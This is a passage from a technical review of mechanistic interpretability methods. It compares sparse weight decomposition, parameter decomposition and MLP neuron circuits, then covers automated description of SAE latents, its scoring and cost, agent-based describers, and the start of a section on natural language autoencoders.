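To find a circuit, the team ranks the units by their estimated effect on a task, keeps the top ones and fixes the rest at their average values. The tasks include choosing a pronoun that matches a name and continuing a date range with a later year. The team measures how much task performance the kept units preserve, and how much the model loses when only those units are fixed at their averages. It compares circuits mainly by the number of active edges, which are the nonzero connections of the kept units.

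SWD needed far fewer edges than transcoders on all the tasks. In one test on the date task, which set removed units to zero instead of their averages, a sparser version of SWD needed 12,303 edges and a transcoder needed 184,320, about 15 times as many. Each transcoder latent has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder circuit contains 48 latents. The SWD circuit has about 16 units with about 768 edges each. The transcoder circuit therefore has about three times as many units, and each unit has about five times as many edges. This version of SWD also increases the model's loss more, by 0.008 compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder.

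Two control experiments help to separate these effects. The team split the same GPT-2 matrix exactly, once with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard factorisation, and once with random directions. Both methods give units that connect to nearly every input and output, and both needed more edges than SWD, so sparse connections do reduce circuit size when it is measured in edges. But when size was measured in units, even the random directions were competitive with SWD on one task and part of another. A small number of units is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition has found meaningful parts.

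The advantage also shrinks when SWD replaces a complete MLP instead of one matrix. In that comparison, transcoders were competitive in several tests.

Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 at once. The combined errors brought the loss to 3.90, and retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and the weight-sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the SWD figure excludes GPT-2's original training data. About a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in OpenAI's sparsest models.

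There is much less evidence on whether people can understand the units. The team examined six high-ranking units from the date task, and four of them responded to numbers, quantities or measurements. They also warn that a different text sample or starting point may produce different units. The same problem makes it hard to treat many SAE latents as the model's own. SWD also doesn't limit how many units are active. Nearly every unit has a nonzero value on every token, so an analyst needs a task to know which units to look at.

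### Components that the model can do without

Parameter decomposition addresses this last problem by requiring that few components matter on any one input. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{c} \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Component *c* measures how strongly the input points along **v**_c and writes the result along **u**_c. The sum can have more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is the part of the matrix that the components don't cover, and training keeps it small.

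A separate network takes the activations as input and gives every component an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each token. If *g* is 0, the component should be unnecessary for that token, so the model's output should stay the same whether the component is on, off or partly on. Training tests this by multiplying each component by a number between *g* and 1 and comparing the resulting predictions with the original ones. It also penalises high importance values, which keeps the number of necessary components small.

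The requirement covers every combination of unnecessary components, so it is much stricter than a test that only deletes them all together. It is meant to rule out the cancelling effects that pruning can exploit in weight-sparse models, because two components that cancel each other out both count as necessary.

There are too many combinations of component strengths to test them all. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, sampled them at random and recovered known mechanisms in toy models. But random samples can miss the harmful combinations. For example, if there are 100 supposedly unnecessary components, of which half add 1 to a word's score and half subtract 1, setting their strengths at random typically changes the score by about 3. Deleting only the 50 that subtract changes it by 50.

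The successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such harmful combinations during training (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). In a post with the same title, the team writes that this search seemed important for finding the right circuit parts, and that it casts doubt on the circuits found by most other methods. The doubt extends to SWD, which tests a circuit by removing all the other units together.

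### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which training used about 10,000. An average token needed 205.

Unused entries in an SAE usually indicate wasted capacity, but in VPD they may indicate that the method has found as many components as it needs. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use, under a slightly different definition, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. VPD discourages splitting because unnecessary components may be switched on at any time. If it had ten narrow copies of one component and marked only one as necessary, switching on the other nine could make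 the output ten times too strong.

A stable number of components would limit the work of describing them, although there could still be a lot of it. This model has about 2,800 non-embedding parameters for every component in use. At the same ratio, a model with 7 billion non-embedding parameters would have about 2.5 million components in use. Nobody has tested whether the ratio holds for larger models.

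VPD also splits attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. Before the adjustment for the distance between tokens, the score that determines how much token *t* attends to token *s* is a sum over pairs of components, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{c,c'} (\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}_c)\,(\mathbf{u}_c \cdot \mathbf{u}_{c'})\,(\mathbf{v}_{c'} \cdot \mathbf{x}_s)$$

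The second layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components, which form 720 pairs. One pair makes tokens attend to those just before them. It works across several attention heads, although researchers would normally credit this behaviour to a single head. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been strong or moderate.

The reconstruction is less convincing. With all components active, the model's loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only the necessary components active, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, about the level the original had reached after 8 to 12% of its training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary degraded that model similarly, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

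The protection against harmful combinations is also limited. The worst combination found after 20 search steps changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, which means the predictions had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but "unnecessary" here still means that a fairly short search found no serious harm.

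At the same sparsity, VPD lost less performance than ordinary transcoders. This advantage disappeared when the team trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD is, although those transcoders did worse on tests they weren't trained for. VPD's components did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on a test of how coherent a unit's examples are, provided the team ignored importance values below 0.1.

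### Parameter decomposition on larger models

In the post narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but tests by two other groups give reason for caution.

Yan and colleagues tried VPD on one GPT-2 matrix, but after 1.6 billion tokens the loss was still too far from the original for a fair comparison of circuits. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained it on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B. They then asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five text examples, four from one component and one from another. It was right 20% of the time, the same as chance. Both groups were promoting rival methods and used VPD on one matrix at a time, so their results may understate how well it can work.

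Cao and colleagues suspect that the training signal gets weaker in deep models, because VPD judges each component by its effect on the final output, many layers later. Their own method, ASPD, compares the components' combined output directly with that of the matrix:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_{c} g_c\,(\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_c$$

Here *g*_c is 1 if component *c* is active and 0 otherwise. An SAE trained at the same time on the residual stream determines which components are active, with one latent for each component. On the Gemma matrix, the language model found the odd example 62% of the time. The components also fired on more distinct sets of tokens than VPD's did.

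The largest model in that study is Qwen3-8B, where ASPD used 2 billion training tokens to decompose one attention matrix into 36,864 components. Qwen3-8B appears to be the largest model on which anyone has both learned a parameter decomposition and tested whether its units are meaningful. Yan and colleagues fitted a simplified version of VPD to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, but only to compare circuit sizes. The largest language model to be decomposed in full is still the 67-million-parameter model that VPD was applied to.

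ASPD loses some of the advantages of parameter decomposition. It needs an activation dictionary again, and Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unnecessary components can be removed in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. That requirement prevents feature splitting in VPD, so splitting could return in ASPD.

### Using the neurons as they are

MLP neurons are the units that take the least work to obtain. Researchers mostly gave up on them because many are polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier circuit studies also made the wrong comparison. Those studies compared SAEs with the MLP's output instead of its neuron activations, which are the values just before the MLP's last matrix mixes them together. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately,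 which favors keeping different information in different neurons, while nothing similar favors the individual coordinates of the output.

The group, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a grammar task. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The team gives each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the preference *m* for the correct verb:

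$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where *v*(*x*) is the neuron's value on the original sentence and *v*(*x*′) its value on the sentence with the other number. If a neuron has the value 2.0 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and raising it by 1 would raise the preference by 0.4, its score is 0.6.

The gradient can change between the two sentences. To account for this, a common method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points in between, which took the team ten backward passes through the model. RelP needs only one pass because it freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron at their values for the sentence, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. It also halves the gradient wherever two signals are multiplied, to avoid counting the same contribution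 twice.

The circuit consists of the highest-scoring neurons, and the team tests it in the original model with all other neurons fixed at their averages. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the numbers in the MLP output, but still somewhat larger than circuits made from SAEs in Llama Scope, a public library for the same model. RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference for the correct verb, and fixing those neurons at their averages removed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues found further support in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

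Neurons are part of the model, so they need no dictionary training and leave no reconstruction error. SAE circuits in the same study could include a node for the dictionary's error, and no one can interpret that node. Researchers can also trace neurons at any point during training, whereas a dictionary may need updating as the model changes.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Anthropic had earlier studied with cross-layer transcoders. The program found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

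These results show that neurons can make up small circuits, but not that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron in the Dallas circuit may do something unrelated on other text. The team chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so they are weak evidence about the other 234. The grammar task is simple, and the number of neurons understates the circuit's complexity. When the team also selected edges, it needed about 100,000 of them to preserve more than 80% of the preference. Because the method freezes attention, it cannot explain how attention patterns form, a limitation it shares with attribution graphs. The circuits also have not been tested with the search for harmful combinations that VPD uses.

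Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. In the meantime, they want researchers to compare any new dictionary method with MLP neurons, since otherwise nobody can tell what the training has gained.

| Unit | Training needed | Error left in the model | Largest model tested |
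|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse path (SWD) | about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for one matrix; 20.6 million for all of GPT-2 | loss up by at most about 0.001 for one matrix; larger for a whole model | Qwen3.5-27B, one matrix |
| Weight component (VPD) | a training run through the whole model | loss up by 0.23 to 0.31 with only the necessary components | 67 million parameters, all layers |
| Weight component tied to a latent (ASPD) | 2 billion tokens for one matrix | some error in the matrix's output | Qwen3-8B, one matrix |
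| MLP neuron | none | none | Gemma 2 9B |

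## Describing millions of latents automatically

Whether analysts divide a model into dictionary latents, weight components or neurons, they get far more parts than they could study by hand. They usually turn to automated interpretability, in which language models write descriptions of the parts and help score them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for this at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and described it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Later systems still use its scoring methods, and its published costs can be used to estimate the cost of describing a whole library of latents.

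### From activating texts to a description

The pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and records where each latent fires. The choice of text matters for rare latents, because the pipeline can't describe a latent that never fires. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents per layer never fired on this text. On text closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired.

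For each latent, the program then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens and gives them to the explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the latent fires, and a list after each passage shows how strongly it fires on each one. The prompt also includes a few worked examples, such as the passage "he was over the moon to find", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 on "over", "the" and "moon", and the description "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Asking the explainer to reason step by step took much longer and did not significantly improve the descriptions.

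The 40 passages can come from the latent's strongest activations or from its whole range. Sampling from the whole range did slightly better on average, but the better choice varied by latent. For one latent, the strongest passages were about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A description based on them scored 0.74 on a test where guessing scores about 0.5, because it missed weaker activations on "buff" and "Buffy". A description based on the whole range included those words and scored 0.93. For another latent, the strongest passages were about food, often leftovers, and gave a description that scored 0.89. With passages from the whole range, the explainer wrote a vague description about tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

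Because the passages are short, Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on more than 32 tokens of context. They left those latents for later work.

### Five ways to score a description

An older test called simulation has a language model use the description to predict how strongly the latent fires on every token, then correlates the predictions with the real values. Paulo and colleagues mostly use simpler tests of whether the description helps a reader separate texts that activate the latent from texts that don't.

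In detection, a judge model reads the description and five short texts, then predicts whether the latent fires on each text. The example here uses invented texts and the latent from the first section that fires on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop".

| Text | Latent fires | Judge, given "the word *stop*" | Judge, given "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| please don't stop now | yes | yes | yes |
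| she can't stop laughing | yes | yes | no |
| a recipe for onion soup | no | no | no |
| the invoice is due on Friday | no | no | no |
| three goals in the first half | no | no | no |

The broad description gets all five right and the narrow one gets four. But the last three texts are like a random sample, which rarely contains "stop". If they were "the next bus stop", "stop the car" and "a full stop", the broad description would get only two right, while the narrow one would still get four.

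Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The program marks tokens in each text, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the description. If the program marks "stop" in the first text and "laughing" in the second, the judge correctly accepts the first and rejects the second with either description. The description "something that continues" would pass detection on these five texts, but it would not help the judge decide which word to expect. A description can also do well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One Gemma latent, described as firing on verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised a marked "is" but could not tell which whole sentences would activate the latent.

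Embedding scoring replaces the judge with a small model of 400 million parameters that turns the description and each text into vectors. The score is the chance that a random activating text lies closer to the description than a random non-activating one. Surprisal scoring makes the same comparison with a different measure. For each text **x**, it calculates how much more probable the text becomes when a base model reads the description **z** first, instead of the filler description **z**₀, "Various unrelated sentences":

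$$v(\mathbf{x}) = \log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z}) - \log p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{z}_0)$$

Intervention scoring is about what a latent does to the output. The program lets the model continue some prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent boosted. A separate language model then estimates how probable the description is, given each continuation:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \text{boosted text}) - \log p(\mathbf{z} \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

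A very strong boost can make the model repeat one word, which is trivial to describe. The team therefore compares only interventions that change next-token probabilities by a similar amount.

People rated how well 81 descriptions fitted their texts, as a check on which scores match human judgement. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

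### Scores across dictionaries

Paulo and colleagues ran the pipeline on several dictionaries and, for comparison, on the most active MLP neurons for each token.

| Units described | Fuzzing, median | Detection, median |
|---|---|---|
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
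| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, MLP | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Latents are clearly easier to describe than neurons, and the wider Gemma dictionary scores a little higher than the narrower one. The test itself may produce that small gain, because wider dictionaries have rarer latents, and even a loose description is enough to tell a rare latent's texts from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries also scored high, which shows that high scores don't require fully trained directions.

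Better explainers hardly raised the scores. Descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a person all had median scores of 0.74 to 0.76 on both tests, while those from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70. Either the larger models already describe latents as well as people do, or the tests are too easy to reveal a difference.

### The cost of describing a whole library

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is an open library for seven of Alibaba's language models. It has 14 sets of SAEs, two for each model, and each set contains one dictionary per layer. Multiplying layers by widths gives the number of latents:

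| Model | Layers | Widths of the two sets | Latents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 32,768 and 32,768 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 65,536 and 65,536 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 32,768 and 32,768 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 65,536 and 65,536 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 81,920 and 81,920 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 6.6 |
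| Total | | | 37.2 |

Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B would cost $200. In a post with prices from July 30, 2024, EleutherAI gives $160 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and $3,400 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For scoring, the paper's estimates assume 100 texts per latent. Applied to the 37.2 million latents, these prices give:

| Step | Per million latents | Whole library |
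|---|---|---|
| Description, GPT-4o mini | $160 | $6,000 |
| Description, Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | $7,400 |
| Description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | $127,000 |
| Embedding score | $500 | $19,000 |
| Detection score, Llama 3.1 70B | $5,880 | $219,000 |
| Fuzzing score, Llama 3.1 70B | $6,760 | $252,000 |
| Simulation score, Llama 3.1 70B, cheapest version | $36,000 | $1.3 million |

The $200 figure looks too low. The paper's scoring costs imply a price of about 35 cents per million tokens, and each description requires 40 passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens before any instructions. At that price, a million descriptions would cost about $450, and describing the whole library would cost about $17,000. Checking the descriptions with both detection and fuzzing would still cost $471,000, about 28 times as much as writing them.

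The calculation assumes that every latent fires often enough to supply the test texts, and the Qwen Team does report that almost all its dictionaries have a negligible number of dead latents. It also assumes that the Qwen texts need as many tokens as those in the paper. The total leaves out the computation for finding the texts on which each latent fires. It uses prices that are about two years old and ignores discounts for prompts that repeat the same instructions. If those repeated tokens were free, scoring would cost about 70% less. Using 200 texts per latent, as Paulo and colleagues did in their own comparisons, would double the scoring cost.

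Suppose a description counts as verified only if its fuzzing score is at least 0.76, the median for the wider Gemma dictionaries. If Qwen's latents score similarly, half of the descriptions would pass, and the library would contain 18.6 million verified ones. Each verified description would cost about 2.6 cents, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 cents for an unchecked one.

Using fewer test texts saves money but makes each score less reliable. If the true score is 0.75, a test with 100 texts typically misses it by about 0.04, and a test with five texts by about 0.19. EleutherAI's post gives a price of $125 per million latents for detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini, using only five texts per latent. Scoring only a sample of the latents also saves money. Testing 1,000 latents from each of the library's 544 dictionaries would cost about $7,000 and show which dictionaries have good descriptions on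 average, though not which descriptions are wrong.

### What the scores miss

A description can pass both tests and still be much too broad. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 10,000, and its description fits one passage in 200, including all those on which the latent fires. Then only 2% of the passages that fit the description activate the latent. But in a test with 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones, an average of only 0.5 non-activating passages would fit the description, so a judge that applied the description perfectly would still score about 0.998. EleutherAI suggested drawing harder counterexamples from latents with similar directions, but its early version did not fully account for latents that fire together.

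Several latents can also share one description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared theirs with at least one other latent. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Identifying one of the 722 latents takes 9.5 bits of information, but the labels provide only 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to a choice between about seven latents.

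The 82% probably overstates the problem for a typical dictionary. Many of the labels concern singular and plural nouns or verbs, so the sample is heavily weighted towards one part of grammar. It also mixes two models and many layers, and the same feature often persists over several layers, where it should keep the same label. McCann expects automatic descriptions to collide at least as often but did not test any. Descriptions from EleutherAI's pipeline are often much longer than the hand-written labels, which average three words, so exact duplicates may be rarer. However, some of the notes accompanying the "plural nouns" labels mention differences that the labels omit, such as firing mainly in algebra or in scientific texts.

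Detection cannot reveal such collisions because it tests each latent by itself. McCann's alternative, discrimination scoring, first finds the eight latents that fire on texts most similar to those that activate the latent under test. For each of these neighbours, it takes four pairs of texts, with one text in each pair activating only the latent under test and the other only the neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge, using the description, gives the right text the higher probability. If "plural nouns" fits both latents equally well, the score is about 0.5.

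McCann estimates that this costs roughly 32 times as much as a detection score, which would be $7 million for the Qwen library. That estimate seems too high if a detection score already covers 100 texts. The 32 pairs contain 64 texts, and judging them one at a time with EleutherAI's instructions would use about 2.4 times as many tokens as detection, which would cost about $530,000 for the library. Finding each latent's neighbours would cost extra.

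More consistent wording could make overlaps easier to spot. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) have language models write descriptions in a structured language instead of free text. These descriptions are about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. But two latents that fit the same pattern would still get the same description.

The usual descriptions also cover only what triggers a latent. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple trigger. Its ordinary description scored 0.6 on detection. Across the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that seem meaningless may make sense once their output is described. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions of single weights avoid part of this problem,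 because their test measures where a weight affects predictions.

Descriptions of latents are hard to test by steering. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's experiments using open SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could steer the model, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. A failed steering test may therefore reflect a poor choice of strength rather than a wrong description.

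### Descriptions from a latent's vectors

Two methods from 2026 need no activating texts for the latents they describe. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to turn a latent's decoder direction into a description. The model receives the same short prompt for every latent. At one layer, the program adds the latent's direction **v** to the activation **h** of certain prompt tokens:

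$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

Here *n̄* is the average length of those activations and α is usually 0.2. If the average length is 100, the program adds a vector of length 20. Training freezes the layers up to this point so that the direction keeps its meaning, and adjusts the later layers until the model writes the right description.

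The training examples came from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of latents. A language model selected descriptions that were specific and well supported by the activating texts. The largest version, based on Gemma 3 27B, learned from 48,000 of them. Another language model compared this version's descriptions of new latents with Neuronpedia's. It judged that they agreed for 52% of the latents that met the training standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Agreement was 81% for latents early in the dictionary, which Matryoshka training tends to make more general. Without training on the Neuronpedia examples, agreement was at most 2.5%. Smaller models did worse, and so did versions for later layers, with agreement of about 25% near the end of the 27B model.

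Agreement is only a rough measure of quality, because Neuronpedia's descriptions can be wrong or too loose. For example, one latent consistently fires most strongly on "forever". Neuronpedia describes it as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the trained model's answer, "forever", is more precise. The test latents also all had good reference descriptions, so the results are little evidence of how well the model would describe latents that the usual pipeline describes badly.

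The trained model can also describe latents from other dictionaries. Without further training, it reached 64 to 66% agreement on the two general test sets for a narrower dictionary at the same layer. For latents from other Gemma 3 models, the team added a linear map that translates directions into the 27B model's space. With this map, agreement for the 1B model's latents was 18%, slightly better than the 15 to 18% from a dedicated small model. For the 4B model's latents, the method did somewhat worse than a dedicated small model. When models change, this method makes it easier to write new descriptions, while shared dictionaries keep the existing ones.

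It also reduces the smallest part of the cost. In the Qwen calculation, generating descriptions with Llama accounts for 2 to 3% of the cost of producing verified ones. Even free descriptions would need nearly the same checks, and training the describing model first requires thousands of good descriptions. The same reservation applies to related models that describe whole activations in words.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use no language model to write descriptions. They compare a latent's two directions with the matrices the model uses to read and predict tokens. If **e** is the encoder direction and **d** the decoder direction, the scores for all tokens are

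$$\mathbf{s}_{in} = W_E\,\mathbf{e}, \qquad \mathbf{s}_{out} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d})$$

Each row of the matrix *W*_E is a token's input vector, and each row of *W*_U corresponds to a possible output token. High values in **s**_in suggest which tokens trigger the latent, and high values in **s**_out suggest which ones it promotes. One Gemma latent has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its top output tokens.

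A latent counts as having a token meaning if its ten top tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own vectors, and if a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest. By this test, about a quarter of the latents for Gemma 2 2B and 9B have a token meaning on the output side. For Llama 3.1 8B, the output-side share rises from almost zero in the first layers to more than half in the last. The input-side share starts high and almost vanishes after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng based the test's thresholds on the median latent in one layer, and different thresholds would give different percentages.

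Latents with a token meaning do affect the output, though. The researchers switched off such latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and paired each with a similar latent that had no token meaning. Switching off the latent with a token meaning changed the top token's score more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

This method takes little computation. For a model with 4,096-number activations and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one set of scores takes about 0.5 billion multiplications, while Llama 3.1 70B needs roughly 90 trillion to read 1,280 tokens. However, the method can't describe concepts that don't correspond to a few similar tokens, such as sarcasm or a logical error. It leaves most latents in the Gemma models without a token meaning, so Liu and Deng also examine whether these latents influence attention in the next layer.

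### Agents that test their own descriptions

Agents, by contrast, do much more work on each latent. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each latent: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. DAFI tests all three and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

To test the input description, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the latent and some near misses that should not. If *A* is the share of the former that activate it and *B* the share of the latter that don't, the input score is

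$$S_{in} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

For the "stop" latent, the description "the word *stop*" would produce prompts such as "the next bus stop". If only one in five activated the latent, *A* would be 0.2. Even if *B* were 1, the score would be only 0.33, although the same description passed the detection example above. To test the output description, DAFI boosts the latent and checks whether the description covers the tokens that become more likely but not those that become less likely. A language model rates the connection from 1 to 5.

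On 100 Gemma Scope latents for Gemma 2 2B, DAFI reached an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent. Its output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method that writes an output description without revising it. DAFI revises its descriptions using the same scores as this comparison, which may exaggerate its lead. But the judgements don't seem to be specific to one model, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with DAFI's judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 87% of the pass decisions for output and 80% of those for the connection.

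The input and output descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29% of the 215 latents for which both were reliable. For another 64%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one latent fires on tourism and promotes names such as "Malibu" and "Puglia". The remaining 7% showed no clear connection, as with a latent that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These percentages come from one small model, and a language model helped to classify the pairs. Still, they suggest that an accurate description of what activates a latent is often a poor guide to its effect on the output.

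*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a similar system called InterpAgent. For each candidate description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. It then ranks the candidates by seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and revises them. The first description of one Gemma latent was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but revision showed that the latent responds to informal French phrasing. If several different descriptions remain about equally good, the system reports that the latent has several meanings.

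A revised description ranked above the original for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. These percentages don't show that revising a description usually improves it, because up to four revised descriptions compete with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Examples such as the French latent do show that revision can improve a description.

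### The cost of a reliable description

Generating descriptions without checking them has become much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, while earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. SAEVerbalizer and the weight-based method don't even need to search for texts that activate each latent.

Token counts are the fairest way to compare the cost of producing reliable descriptions, because prices change and the methods use different models. The table applies the Qwen calculation's price of 35 cents per million tokens to both methods, although DAFI's model may cost more or less.

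| Method | Tokens per latent | Cost per latent | Share that pass | Cost per passing description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI pipeline with detection and fuzzing | about 38,000 | 1.3 cents | 50% | 2.6 cents |
| DAFI | 758,000 | 27 cents | 86% | 31 cents |

The pipeline and DAFI have very different pass marks. The pipeline's pass mark is the median fuzzing score, so half of its descriptions pass by definition. DAFI passes a description only if at least 80% of the matching prompts activate the latent, at least 80% of the near misses do not, and the output score is at least 50%. A description that passes DAFI is therefore more useful, but these results don't show that equally reliable descriptions have become cheaper.

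DAFI's first drafts, based on activating texts from Neuronpedia, already had an input score of 82.1%, and revision added 9.3 percentage points. For someone who only needs to know what activates a latent, it may be better to write one description with a strong model and test it against near misses. Revision seems to matter more when all three descriptions have to be right. DAFI keeps notes on successful revisions, and after 120 latents these notes had raised the share of new latents that passed all three tests from 58% to 92%. On Qwen-Scope latents for Qwen3-1.7B, the notes reduced the tokens per latent from 434,000 to 371,000. At the same price per token, describing the whole library would still cost about $4.8 million, and the average output score in that test was only 49%.

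Agents are more affordable when the analyst needs only a small part of a dictionary. Testing 1,000 latents with DAFI would cost about $270 at this price, but someone has to choose them first. InterpAgent can choose them by comparing activations on two groups of prompts, such as Spanish text and other text, after which a language model discards at least 96% of the candidates. This finds latents that respond to a topic the analyst already has in mind. To find unexpected ones, the analyst still has to search the cheap descriptions, and can miss a latent whose description is too vague or covers only what activates it.

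## Natural language autoencoders: putting activations into words without a dictionary

The methods in the previous section describe individual parts of a model, such as latents, so an analyst has to choose which parts to look at. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a whole activation into a few paragraphs of text, so it needs no dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. An NLA learns mainly from how well the activation can be rebuilt from its text, whereas models trained to describe SAE latents learn from existing descriptions.

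### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation **h** and writes an explanation *z*. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only the explanation and produces a new activation. Training minimises the average squared error between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\mathbf{h})}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - AR(z) \rVert_2^2$$

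This is the reconstruction error of an SAE, with text in place of the list of latents. There is no sparsity penalty, but an explanation has to fit into about 500 tokens.

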